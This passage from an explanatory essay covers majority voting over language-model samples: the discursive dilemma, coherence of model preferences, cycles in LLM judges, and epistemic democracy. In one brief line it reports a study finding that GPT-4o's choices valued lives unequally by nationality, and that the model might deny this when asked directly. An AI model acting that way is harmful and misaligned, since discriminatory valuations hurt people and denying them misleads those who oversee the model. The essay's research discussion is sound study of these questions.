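The more conditions there are, the more accurate voters must be on each one. If R requires k conditions, all of them true, competence on each must exceed the k-th root of one half to avoid the contradiction in a large group. This is 0.79 for three conditions and 0.93 for ten. Samples that are right 90% of the time on each of ten release conditions will be right about the release only 35% of the time. In a large group of such samples, the majority would then judge that the patch meets every condition but vote against releasing it.

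### How much depends on independence between P and Q?

These results assume that a voter who is right about P is no more likely than others to be right about Q. List warns that a strong link between the two judgments would make contradictions much rarer. If voters were right about P exactly when they were right about Q, their competence on R would also be 0.6, and the majority verdicts would never contradict one another.

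This matters for language models because a sample based on a correct reading of the patch is probably more likely to be right about both the charges and the refunds. With competence 0.6 on each, the correlation between being right about P and being right about Q must exceed about 0.58 for a majority to accept R in a large vote. A weak correlation would therefore leave the result unchanged for large groups.

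Large enough majorities for P and Q also rule out the contradiction, whatever the correlation. If seven of nine samples accept P and seven accept Q, at least five must accept both, which is a majority for R. If only six accept each, as few as three may accept both.

*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) extends List's analysis to any number of premises and any logical link between premises and conclusion. It allows voters' underlying judgments to be correlated, as long as the random errors added to them are independent. The highest possible chance of a contradiction is either zero or, as the number of voters n grows, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or stays above some fixed positive level. In the last case, adding voters does not remove the problem.

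List contrasts this with cycles. Suppose each voter is only slightly more likely to rank the correct option first than any other option, and ranks the rest at random in proportion to the same probabilities. The chance of a cycle then approaches zero as the group grows. But if each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong about P and about Q, a large group is almost certain to face the discursive dilemma when both are true.

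List cites a study of a 1990 referendum in California as anecdotal support. Voters decided separately on three environmental proposals, and fewer than 6% of the sampled voters supported the winning combination. Voters would presumably have rejected that combination if they had voted on it as a package. But people vote on environmental policy partly according to their values, so the example shows how votes can clash but provides little evidence about competence on questions of fact.

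### Consistency can cost accuracy

A natural repair would be to copy Kemeny's rule and choose the consistent set of judgments with the fewest disagreements with the voters. This guarantees consistency but does badly in the example of the patch. On average, a voter with competence 0.6 agrees with 1.56 of the three judgments in the correct set, which accepts P, Q and R, but with 1.64 of the judgments in a set that accepts P and rejects Q and R. A large group would therefore accept just one of P and Q and reject R. Only one of its three verdicts would be right, compared with two before the repair.

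The rule works for rankings because, in Condorcet's model, each comparison is a separate piece of evidence. In the example, voters deduce R from P and Q, so their votes on R add no new evidence. Counting those votes gives extra weight to the voters' doubts about P and Q.

Dietrich and List discuss another rule that does better here. Each voter submits a complete set of judgments, and the most common set wins. In a large group, the correct set gets 36% of the votes, two of the incorrect sets get 24% each and the last gets 16%. The winning set is one that some voter submitted, so it is consistent if every voter's set is. However, long checklists split the vote among too many sets. With ten conditions there are 1,024 possible sets, and at competence 0.6 only about 0.6% of samples would give the correct one. Voting only on the conditions and deducing R from the results would avoid this.

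### Do language models' votes show the dilemma?

No published study appears to have tested the discursive dilemma in votes by language models, and the closest experiments study related problems. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found that models give conflicting answers to simple related questions, in some cases because they answered "before" more often than "after". These conflicts were within a model's answers, not between majority verdicts. The researchers developed methods for removing them but found no effective way to make the answers both consistent and accurate.

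*Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer, because it uses majority voting to build structured models from text that must satisfy constraints. It describes earlier extensions of self-consistency as unsuitable for this task because they rely on language models alone. That is a reason to check a combined result against its constraints, but it doesn't show how often majority verdicts conflict.

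Such a measurement would be fairly easy to make with language models. Liu and Xia say evidence on human groups is scarce because bodies such as courts decide rarely and often on sensitive matters. A language model can give hundreds of judgments on P, Q and R for questions with known answers. Researchers could then count how often the majority verdicts contradict one another and check whether this becomes more common as they add samples.

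The result would probably depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Quick one-word verdicts hardly vary from sample to sample, so large majorities would often rule out the dilemma. Samples with separate chains of reasoning vary more, so voting could improve accuracy more but could also produce more contradictions.

Consistency would also depend on whether each sample answers all three questions together. If the agent asks about P, Q and R in separate prompts, the answers about R don't have to be consistent with the answers about P and Q. If the most likely answers to the three prompts conflict, taking more samples makes the contradiction more certain, as it did with the separate votes on pairs of aims.

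## What do a model's preferences look like when it is asked many times?

Researchers have tested how coherent language models' preferences are by asking them to choose between the same pairs of options many times and checking whether the counts fit a single ranking. Two of these studies seem to disagree. One found almost no cycles in the largest models it tested, but the other found that all seven of its models showed patterns of choice that an ordinary noisy ranking can't produce.

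### One scale for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and the model had to answer A or B. In most experiments they asked each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order. The 500 outcomes on their list make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about them all, so their program began with a random selection, then added pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had rarely come up before.

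They then fitted a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. In their version, the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The model picks x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ has the same meaning as in the one-factor model described earlier. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is one half, for example, the model picks x 84% of the time.

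Like Kemeny's rule, this method gives a consistent ranking even for a model that answers at random, so the evidence of coherence is how well the ranking fits the model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three outcomes at random and calculated the probability that a model's choices among them formed a cycle. That probability fell as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest ones, compared with 25% for random choices. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better in larger models. A simple readout of those models' internal activations predicted the choices almost as well.

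The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, or relabelled the options. Some were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this when asked directly.

### Indifference or incoherence?

Models sometimes favour an option because of its position. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two options, it tended to answer A whichever option was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference when the prompt allows only two answers. Averaging a model's answers over both orders of the options turns "always A" into an even split, and the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better with this averaging. But a bias toward one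 letter that only decides close calls would produce the same improvement.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, take the opposite view of position effects. They had 20 models choose between two questions, mostly from Quora, and then answer the one they chose. The models therefore had to act on their choices, unlike in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between a general intelligence index and the logarithm of the cycle rate.

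These cycle rates come from the models' raw choices, including any effect of position. When Wang, Lobanova and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation was −0.43, which could easily be due to chance with only 14 models. In a second experiment, where models chose between professional tasks, the correlation without the biased models was −0.25. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from a decline in position bias. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues still prefer the results for all 20 models, because they regard cyclic choices as incoherent whatever the cause.

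The two approaches can describe the same behaviour very differently. If a model always picks the first option and the order is random, its raw choices will form cycles a quarter of the time, but averaging over both orders will make it look indifferent between all the options. The raw choices matter for an agent, since it always sees its options in some order. But a developer can remove most of this effect by asking each question in both orders.

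### Do the rankings guide other behaviour?

Zhou and Ackerman repeated the utility fitting with seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). The outcomes the models compared were policies, or numbers of lives saved among particular nationalities, religions or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. The models' choices also did well on checks for transitivity.

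They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They told each model it was in a competition to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical incident or a translation. If it won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of three other models compared the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

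Texts written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The models were capable of better work. Texts written after a direct appeal for effort beat texts written without one 76.8% of the time. However, when winning would fund something plainly harmful, the models that didn't refuse wrote worse texts than when no outcome was mentioned.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between described outcomes are no evidence that those outcomes motivate a model in other settings. Their experiment supports this for the quality of writing, and their fits confirm that the choices are coherent. But the experiment doesn't show that preferences have no effect on actions. Choosing a task is itself an action, and the models in Wang, Lobanova and colleagues' experiment had clear preferences among tasks. For instance, all 20 preferred explaining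 concepts to recommending products.

### A stricter test than counting cycles

A set of choices can contain no cycles and still not fit one ordinary ranking. Suppose the software agent's model has three aims, and ranks speed first, then security, then readability in 70% of its answers, and readability first, then speed, then security in the other 30%. Each time the model is asked to compare two aims, its answer follows a new random draw from these rankings.

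| Choice | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Speed over security | 100% |
| Security over readability | 70% |
| Speed over readability | 70% |

The majorities rank speed first, security second and readability third, without a cycle. But if the answers came from a single scale, speed and readability would be furthest apart on it, so speed should beat readability at least as often as it beats security. Speed beats security every time, but it beats readability only 70% of the time.

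This requirement, called *strong stochastic transitivity*, is that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. It holds whenever each option has a fixed score, independent random noise from the same distribution is added to each score, and the option with the higher total wins.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied this test to seven open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. They used four sets of 50 items. Two sets call for value judgments or taste:

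- Moral dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars. The model chose which of two pedestrians to sacrifice. The pedestrians differed in age, sex, occupation and status, and in whether they were crossing legally.
- Jokes, where the model chose the funnier of two.

The other two have correct answers:

- US cities, where the model chose the one with more people.
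- Radioactive isotopes, where the model chose the one with the longer half-life, the time it takes half of a sample to decay.

Chawla and colleagues had each model compare all 1,225 pairs in each set several times, using four versions of the prompt and both orders of presentation. They labelled the options with random letters so that a bias toward the letter A couldn't favour any particular item.

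They measured the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity over all sets of three items. Because each pair has a limited number of answers, chance alone produces some shortfall even when there is only one ordering. To estimate how much, they scored each item by its average share of wins and fitted a curve that predicts the probability of winning from the gap between two scores. The curve could take any shape as long as a wider gap never meant a lower probability. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the measured one.

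The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all 28 combinations of model and item set. When Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each prompt and order of presentation, the real shortfall was larger in all 28, so differences in wording or position can't be the whole explanation. The excess ranged from only 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

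A model with only one ordering can also fail this test if some options are noisier than others. Suppose speed has a mean score of 1.1, security 1.0 and readability 0. The scores for speed and security hardly vary, but the score for readability has a standard deviation of 2. Speed then beats security practically every time, security beats readability 69% of the time, and speed beats readability 71% of the time. These shares are almost the same as in the table, but they come from a single ordering with a lot of uncertainty about readability. The utility function in Mazeika and colleagues' study allows for this by giving each outcome its own variance, while Chawla and colleagues' test assumes equal noise.

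Unequal noise of this kind can't explain a cycle among majorities, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found such cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

### How many orderings?

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers come from several orderings, each consistent on its own. They compare these orderings to Condorcet's voters. In their statistical description, each answer begins with a random draw of one ordering from up to five, which can have different weights. With probability α, the answer is then a coin toss. Otherwise, item i beats item j with probability 1/(1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ)), where θᵢ and θⱼ are the items' scores in the chosen ordering. This formula is the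 *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way of turning scores into chances of winning.

The table gives the estimated number of orderings, adjusted for their weights. Two equally common orderings count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. An asterisk marks estimates where the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
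|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

No model has the same number of orderings for every type of question. Gemma 4 31B has one ordering on moral dilemmas but about three on jokes, while Gemma 3 12B has about two on moral dilemmas and one on jokes. A developer who checked Gemma 4 only on moral dilemmas could wrongly conclude that it has one ordering for every type of question.

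Chawla and colleagues also analysed people's answers to the moral dilemmas, and estimated 2.57 orderings of whom to spare. The most common, with a weight of 59%, ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. Another, with a weight of 26%, ranks doctors, executives and people who obey the law above children and pregnant women. Gemma 4's single ordering resembles the most common human one, while neither of Gemma 3's main orderings resembles either of the two.

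Adding orderings always fits the same data at least as well, so predicting held-out answers is a fairer test. Chawla and colleagues set aside a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering. The improvement was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities, which makes the estimate of three orderings for Gemma 4 on jokes less secure. The comparison also didn't include a single ordering with a separate noise level for each item.

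Such a comparison might matter, because several orderings can't account for all the violations. In 8 of the 28 combinations, the estimated number of orderings is 1.00, yet all 8 failed the test for a single noisy ordering. Gemma 4 on moral dilemmas is one of these, with an average excess shortfall of about 3 points. It's possible that some items are noisier than others, which would explain these failures.

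Estimates close to five are also uncertain, because the method allows at most five orderings. On artificial data, it recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like several orderings, and that their only evidence for the orderings they inferred is the choices themselves. They suggest looking for signs of these orderings in models' written reasoning or internal activations. A more direct check would be to ask a model for a complete ranking in one response and repeat this many times. If there are a few distinct orderings, the rankings should fall into a few groups. The seven models are also fairly small, so the results may not hold for leading models.

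### Several orderings of the same facts

The true order of cities by population doesn't depend on values. Even so, four of the seven models had more than two estimated orderings for cities, and four had about two or more for half-lives.

Many of the conflicts involved particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but forty-first in its most common ordering. Sets of three cities that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity more than twice as often as the average set. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville.

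Chawla and colleagues attribute multiple orderings to confusion in factual sets and to competing values in moral ones. The first explanation is easy to check against census figures, but the second is harder to establish because both kinds of set show the same statistical pattern. A model with three orderings of moral dilemmas might be applying three sets of values, or it might be confused about how to classify certain pedestrians. Gemma 4's ordering is similar to the most common human one, which is some evidence that values are involved, at least for that model.

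A model with a single ordering isn't necessarily accurate either. OLMo 3 7B had only one ordering for half-lives, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge of a subject may settle on one uninformative ordering.

### How both studies can be right

In the example with speed, security and readability, 30% of the answers come from a second ordering, but the majorities contain no cycle. A utility function fitted to these answers would rank speed first, security second and readability third, and would predict the more common answer for all three pairs. Mazeika and colleagues measured accuracy by checking whether the outcome with the higher fitted utility was the one the model chose more often. A perfect score would therefore not show whether the remaining answers were random or followed another ordering.

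Single answers can form a cycle even when the majority answers don't. If the agent asks about each pair once, it will always get speed over security, but it will get security over readability with probability 0.7 and readability over speed with probability 0.3. The three answers therefore form a cycle 21% of the time. Taking more samples and using the majority answer for each pair would remove the cycle here, but not in the earlier example with three equally common rankings.

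A low cycle rate is still informative. If it is calculated from individual answers, it means that different orderings rarely conflict over the same three outcomes. But a rate calculated from majorities, as in the example, could miss a substantial second ordering.

The two studies also tested different models on different items. Mazeika and colleagues' largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, has more than ten times as many parameters as any of Chawla and colleagues' models. The larger models may really have had fewer orderings. Fitting both a mixture and a single ordering with unequal noise to the same answers from a large model would help settle this.

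Averages can also hide differences between models. On the moral dilemmas, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar average rankings, but some of their underlying orderings differ, so replacing one model with the other could change the answers to individual questions.

### Cycles in model judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two responses is better. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that such judges can have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In benchmarks that compare every system with the same baseline, this makes the final ranking depend on which baseline is used. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, note that even GPT-4 has cyclic preferences, and that six prompt templates had done little to reduce them.

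Averaging doesn't remove these cycles. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, had Qwen3-14B compare responses to 100 prompts, showing each pair in both orders and averaging five verdicts per comparison. The judge often had cyclic preferences once there were enough responses to compare. For some prompts, every response lost to at least one other, so there was no clear best response. Having the judge assess each item on a checklist separately made cycles less common but didn't eliminate them.

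These results conflict less with a cycle rate below 1% than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues counted a prompt as cyclic if its responses contained any cycle. Ten responses form 120 sets of three. If each set had a 1% chance of being a cycle, independently of the others, about 70% of prompts would contain at least one. The sets overlap, so this figure is rough, but it shows how a low rate per set can become a frequent problem for someone ranking a long list. The responses in this experiment also came from one model, so many were probably close in quality.

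### The same dilemma told differently

Repeating a prompt shows only how stable the answers to that prompt are. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had models imitate real voters and fill in several kinds of ballot, such as choosing one option or giving points to several. GPT-4o mini's choices agreed across ballot types 74.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% for people. Majumdar and colleagues call this measure "transitivity", but it measures agreement between ballot types and doesn't test for cycles.

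Moral judgments can also depend on who tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgments from four models on everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They varied how each story was told without changing the underlying conflict. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the judgment stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but flipped when the point of view changed.

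A developer who repeated one version of such a story would see stable answers and might take them for a settled moral view. Sensitivity to point of view may not conflict with the stable rankings in Mazeika and colleagues' study, which varied how the question was presented but not the point of view. A change in point of view can also justify a different judgment if it changes what a reader would infer about the people involved.

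Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that flips were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, and that how consistently a model judged the original story across repeated samples helped to predict whether its judgment would flip, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.71 across the four models. Disagreement among samples is therefore a useful reason to look at a dilemma more closely, but agreement is only weak evidence that the judgment would stay the same if the story were told differently.

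## Why do accuracy gains from voting say little about coherent preferences?

Voting over 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy on school mathematics by almost 18 points. Such a gain doesn't mean that voting will also make a model's preferences coherent, so that an agent would stop preferring speed to security, security to readability and readability to speed. Voting could be expected to do that if inconsistent preferences were always random slips, but they often have other causes, and a gain in accuracy doesn't show which causes are at work.

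An accuracy score counts correct answers one question at a time, so it doesn't depend on how the answers relate to one another. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* describes a model that gave almost perfect driving directions in New York City. The street map implied by its answers contained many streets that don't exist. When researchers closed some real ones, its performance dropped sharply.

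A test of coherence compares several answers with one another and doesn't need an answer key. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures incoherence in probability forecasts by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against them. In a simplified example, a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. Someone who trusted both forecasts would pay 60 cents for each of two bets, one on rain and one on no rain, that return a dollar if they win. Only one can win, so the buyer is sure to lose 20 cents. Tomorrow's weather is needed to judge which forecast was better, but not to detect the incoherence.

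Voting removes the random variation between samples and keeps whatever the model tends to say. This improves accuracy on factual questions if the model tends to be right, and it makes preferences more coherent if the model's tendencies fit a single ordering. A model can meet either condition without the other, so accuracy gains from voting are little evidence that its preferences are coherent.

A model's tendencies can be stable without being consistent with each other. Wolfram and Schein found in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* that GPT-4o makes the same mistakes when a prompt is rephrased or written in another language, so a vote over rephrased prompts would probably keep those mistakes. But they also found that substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often gave inconsistent results.

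### The same vote shares with and without a cycle

Suppose two systems each compare three options, A, B and C, two at a time, with a separate and independent vote on each pair. In both systems, the favoured option wins each vote with probability 2/3.

The *ordered system* has one order, A, B, C, with noise around it, so it favours A over B, B over C and A over C. The *circular system* draws a ranking for each vote from the equal mixture of ABC, BCA and CAB described earlier, so it favours A over B, B over C and C over A. In each pair, the favoured option's vote share is the same in both systems, which differ only in whether they favour A or C when comparing those two.

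Let M be the probability that a majority picks the favoured option. With one vote per pair, M is 2/3. With three votes, it is (2/3)³ + 3 × (2/3)² × 1/3 = 20/27, or about 74%.

The ordered system works like Condorcet's model, so its chance of a cycle is M(1 − M), as shown earlier:

- One vote per pair: 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, or 22%.
- Three votes per pair: 20/27 × 7/27 = 140/729, or 19%.

The circular system produces a cycle when all three verdicts go to the favoured options, or when none do. The probability is M³ + (1 − M)³:

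- One vote per pair: 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3, or 33%.
- Three votes per pair: (20/27)³ + (7/27)³ = 8,343/19,683, or 42%.

As the number of votes grows, M approaches 1. The chance of a cycle then approaches 0 in the ordered system and 1 in the circular one.

Accuracy can't be measured if the options are aims, such as speed and security. Suppose instead that the options are cities compared by population, with A the largest and C the smallest. The ordered system's accuracy is then M. The circular system more often picks the larger city in two pairs and the smaller city in the third, so its average accuracy is (1 + M)/3.

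| Votes per pair | Ordered: accuracy | Ordered: chance of a cycle | Circular: accuracy | Circular: chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 22% | 55.6% | 33% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 19% | 58.0% | 42% |
| 9 | 85.5% | 12% | 61.8% | 63% |
| 25 | 95.8% | 4% | 65.3% | 88% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 66.7% | 100% |

Voting makes both systems more accurate, but it makes one more coherent and the other less.

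The circular system can't be recognised by its smaller gain either. A system with noise around the mistaken order B, A, C also leans the right way on two pairs and the wrong way on one, so its accuracy matches the circular system's in every row of the table. But its chance of a cycle is M(1 − M), which falls to zero as M approaches 1.

### How often do the tendencies form a cycle?

The circular system is unusual. In a simulation, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) found that only about 6% of the possible mixtures of the six ways to rank three options produce a majority cycle. With the other 94%, enough votes on each pair would almost always give consistent verdicts.

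Voting can produce a consistent ranking even when a model switches between two opposite ones. If the model follows ABC two-thirds of the time and CBA one-third of the time, each separate vote has the same probabilities as in the ordered system, and voting suppresses CBA.

Voting may therefore make many models' choices among three options more transitive. But the mixtures in real models aren't drawn at random, and a long list of options contains many sets of three, any of which could form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues found cycles among the majority choices of real models. Finding out whether a particular model has cycles requires checking its majority choices on all three pairs in a set.

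Many AI systems count only first choices, which reveal even less about preferences than pairwise comparisons do. *Compare to Correct* (2026) gives two sets of rankings with the same first-choice votes but different winners in pairwise comparisons. In one set, the option with the most first-choice votes loses to another option in a pairwise comparison.

The software agent's vote of four for speed, three for security and two for readability also doesn't show whether the preferences behind it are coherent. In the rankings given earlier, the majority preferences formed a cycle. If the three samples that put security first had ranked speed second instead of last, speed would beat security by six to three and readability by seven to two, and security would beat readability by seven to two. There would be no cycle, but the count of first choices would still be four, three and two.

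### Coherent and wrong

A system that always ranks the three cities C, B, A never produces a cycle but gets every comparison wrong. Extra samples don't help, because every sample gives the same ranking. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent* (2025) gives another example of being consistent but wrong, an imaginary model in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers exactly one square metre.

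A judge that ranks responses by a single criterion has transitive preferences, even if the criterion is irrelevant. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer of two responses can't produce a cycle, because "longer than" is transitive. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions a preference for longer responses as a bias that most judges on a panel might share. It warns that without known answers, nobody can tell a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

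List points out that procedures can also contradict one another even when each gives consistent verdicts. In the earlier court case, the defendant is liable if the court deduces liability from the majority verdicts on the contract and the action, but not if it adopts the third judge's verdicts. At most one of these sets of verdicts can be entirely true.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) measured both properties in four models that judged summaries. For each of 30 documents, the models compared summaries from eight systems in pairs, judging which held together better. Gupta and Kumar then compared each model's overall ranking of the systems with human ratings, using a measure that is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. They also tried a ranking method that removes every cycle by reversing as few verdicts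 as possible.

| Judge | Sets of three that formed a cycle | Agreement with people | Agreement after removing cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 0.714 | 0.643 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 0.071 | 0.071 |

Random choices would form cycles 25% of the time, so Mistral's choices were highly transitive. But its ranking of the eight systems hardly agreed with people's. The two rankings agreed on 15 of the 28 pairs and disagreed on 13, which gives a score of 0.071.

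After the cycles were removed, one judge agreed with the human ratings on one more pair and another on one fewer. This is weak evidence about repairs in general, since these judges had few cycles to remove. Human ratings of summaries are also only a stand-in for a correct answer. Still, a developer who knew only Mistral's cycle rate would have badly overestimated how well it judged.

### Larger models are both more accurate and more transitive

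The best argument for linking accuracy to coherence comes from comparisons between models. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, had fewer cycles in their preferences. If accuracy and coherence rise together as models improve, a gain in accuracy may be a sign of coherence.

The more transitive judges also tended to be the better ones in a study by Qian and colleagues. The researchers estimated the reliability of eight small open models as judges without human labels, from how well each judge's comparisons fitted a ranking inferred from all eight. These estimates had correlations with freedom from cycles of 0.90 on summaries and 0.93 on dialogue responses. Their correlations with agreement with human ratings were 0.72 and 0.67, respectively.

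A plausible reason for this is that a model that knows more makes fewer slips, which leads to both more correct answers and fewer accidental cycles. If the ordered system's competence rose from 2/3 to 0.9, its chance of a cycle with one vote per pair would fall from 22% to 9%. Someone who had to guess which of two unfamiliar models had more coherent preferences could sensibly pick the one with the higher benchmark score.

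But these comparisons are between models that differ in size, training data and much else. Voting changes only the output of a fixed model, and the next choice the agent makes without a vote comes from the same distribution as before. So even if more accurate models tend to have more coherent preferences, raising a model's accuracy by voting doesn't necessarily make its preferences more coherent.

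Other changes to how a model works don't always improve accuracy and coherence together either. Chain-of-thought prompting helped voting achieve its large gains in mathematics. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that using it with model judges reduced position bias but made non-transitive preferences more common.

Training can have a similar effect. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B violated transitivity in 20% of sets of four responses, while a reasoning model built on the Llama 8B architecture did so in 45%. They suspect that training on mathematics had damaged the reasoning model's ability to judge. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 mostly made transitive choices, and that the only violations came from versions with extra training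 for conversation or following instructions.

These results suggest that the pattern across models is a poor guide to what happens when a developer changes one thing about a model. They don't show that accuracy and coherence work against each other, because they don't compare accuracy and transitivity on the same choices.

### What evidence would support the inference?

The most useful evidence would be accuracy and cycle rates for the same system before and after voting. No published study appears to report both measures for votes over repeated samples.

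Wang, Song and colleagues come closest, with a different way of combining a judge's answers. The usual method shows a judge each pair of responses in both orders and records a tie if the two verdicts disagree. Their method adds the judge's probabilities for each outcome (win, loss or tie) across both orders, then picks the outcome with the highest total. The table shows the results before and after this change.

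| Judge | Sets of four that violated transitivity | Verdicts that matched the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% → 8.1% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% → 3.8% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% → 1.9% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% → 2.8% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Here accuracy and coherence improved together in a fixed model, which gives some support for inferring one from the other. But ties could explain much of both improvements. Most of the original violations involved ties, as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. The scoring also counts a tie as wrong whenever the answer key names a winner. A method that records fewer ties can therefore improve both scores without making the judge's underlying preferences more coherent.

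Even here, the gain in accuracy is a poor measure of the gain in coherence. Violations fell by between 73% and 81% for all four judges, but accuracy rose by anywhere from 1.2 to 6.9 points.

Combining both orders also offsets a judge's tendency to favour one position. Voting over repeated samples of a prompt with a fixed order would keep that tendency and make its effect more certain.

A direct test might not need new data. Chawla and colleagues already have repeated answers from seven models about city populations and moral dilemmas. Researchers could draw one, three or nine of a model's answers for each pair, take the majority, and measure how accuracy on cities and the cycle rates for both kinds of question change with the number of votes.

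Accuracy gains from voting would be stronger evidence of coherent preferences if the models that improved most on cities also had the largest drop in cycles on moral dilemmas. A drop in cycles on cities alone wouldn't be enough, because a model can have one ordering for facts and several for values. Seven models are also too few to establish more than a rough pattern.

A developer can check whether an agent's preferences are coherent without waiting for such a study, because cycles in those preferences show up in the verdicts themselves. The developer would need only three comparisons for the software agent's three aims, and 45 for ten aims, with each comparison repeated in both orders. Wrong tendencies are harder to find without an answer key. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Althoubi tried two ways of using a few samples to decide which problems to vote on, and neither prevented the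 losses from voting.

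## Can questions of value have correct answers, and would the votes show it?

Some political philosophers hold that a vote on values can be right or wrong, just as a vote on facts can. On their view, whether a law is just doesn't depend on how anyone votes, and a majority may be more likely than one person to judge it correctly. If they are right, the jury theorem could apply to values, and a model's majority verdict on a moral dilemma could be evidence of the right answer. Their opponents think that questions of value have no correct answers, or that the result of a vote deserves respect only because the procedure was fair.

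### Does a majority express a will or estimate one?

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave an early version of the first view in *The Social Contract* (1762). He says that citizens who vote on a law are judging whether it conforms to the *general will*, or roughly the common good. Those who lose the vote learn that they were mistaken: "what I took to be the general will was not" (quoted in Schwartzberg 2015, *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*).

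The political scientist William Riker attacked this idea in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), drawing on the results of Condorcet, Arrow and their successors. He argued that vote outcomes are too unstable and ambiguous to express a popular will. Ingham (2013) quotes his conclusion that populism fails "merely because it is empty". For Riker, the point of elections is to let citizens remove officials.

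Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in 1986 that a vote can be evidence of the general will without being what the general will consists of. In the same symposium, the philosopher Joshua Cohen set out this *epistemic* view of democracy in three parts:

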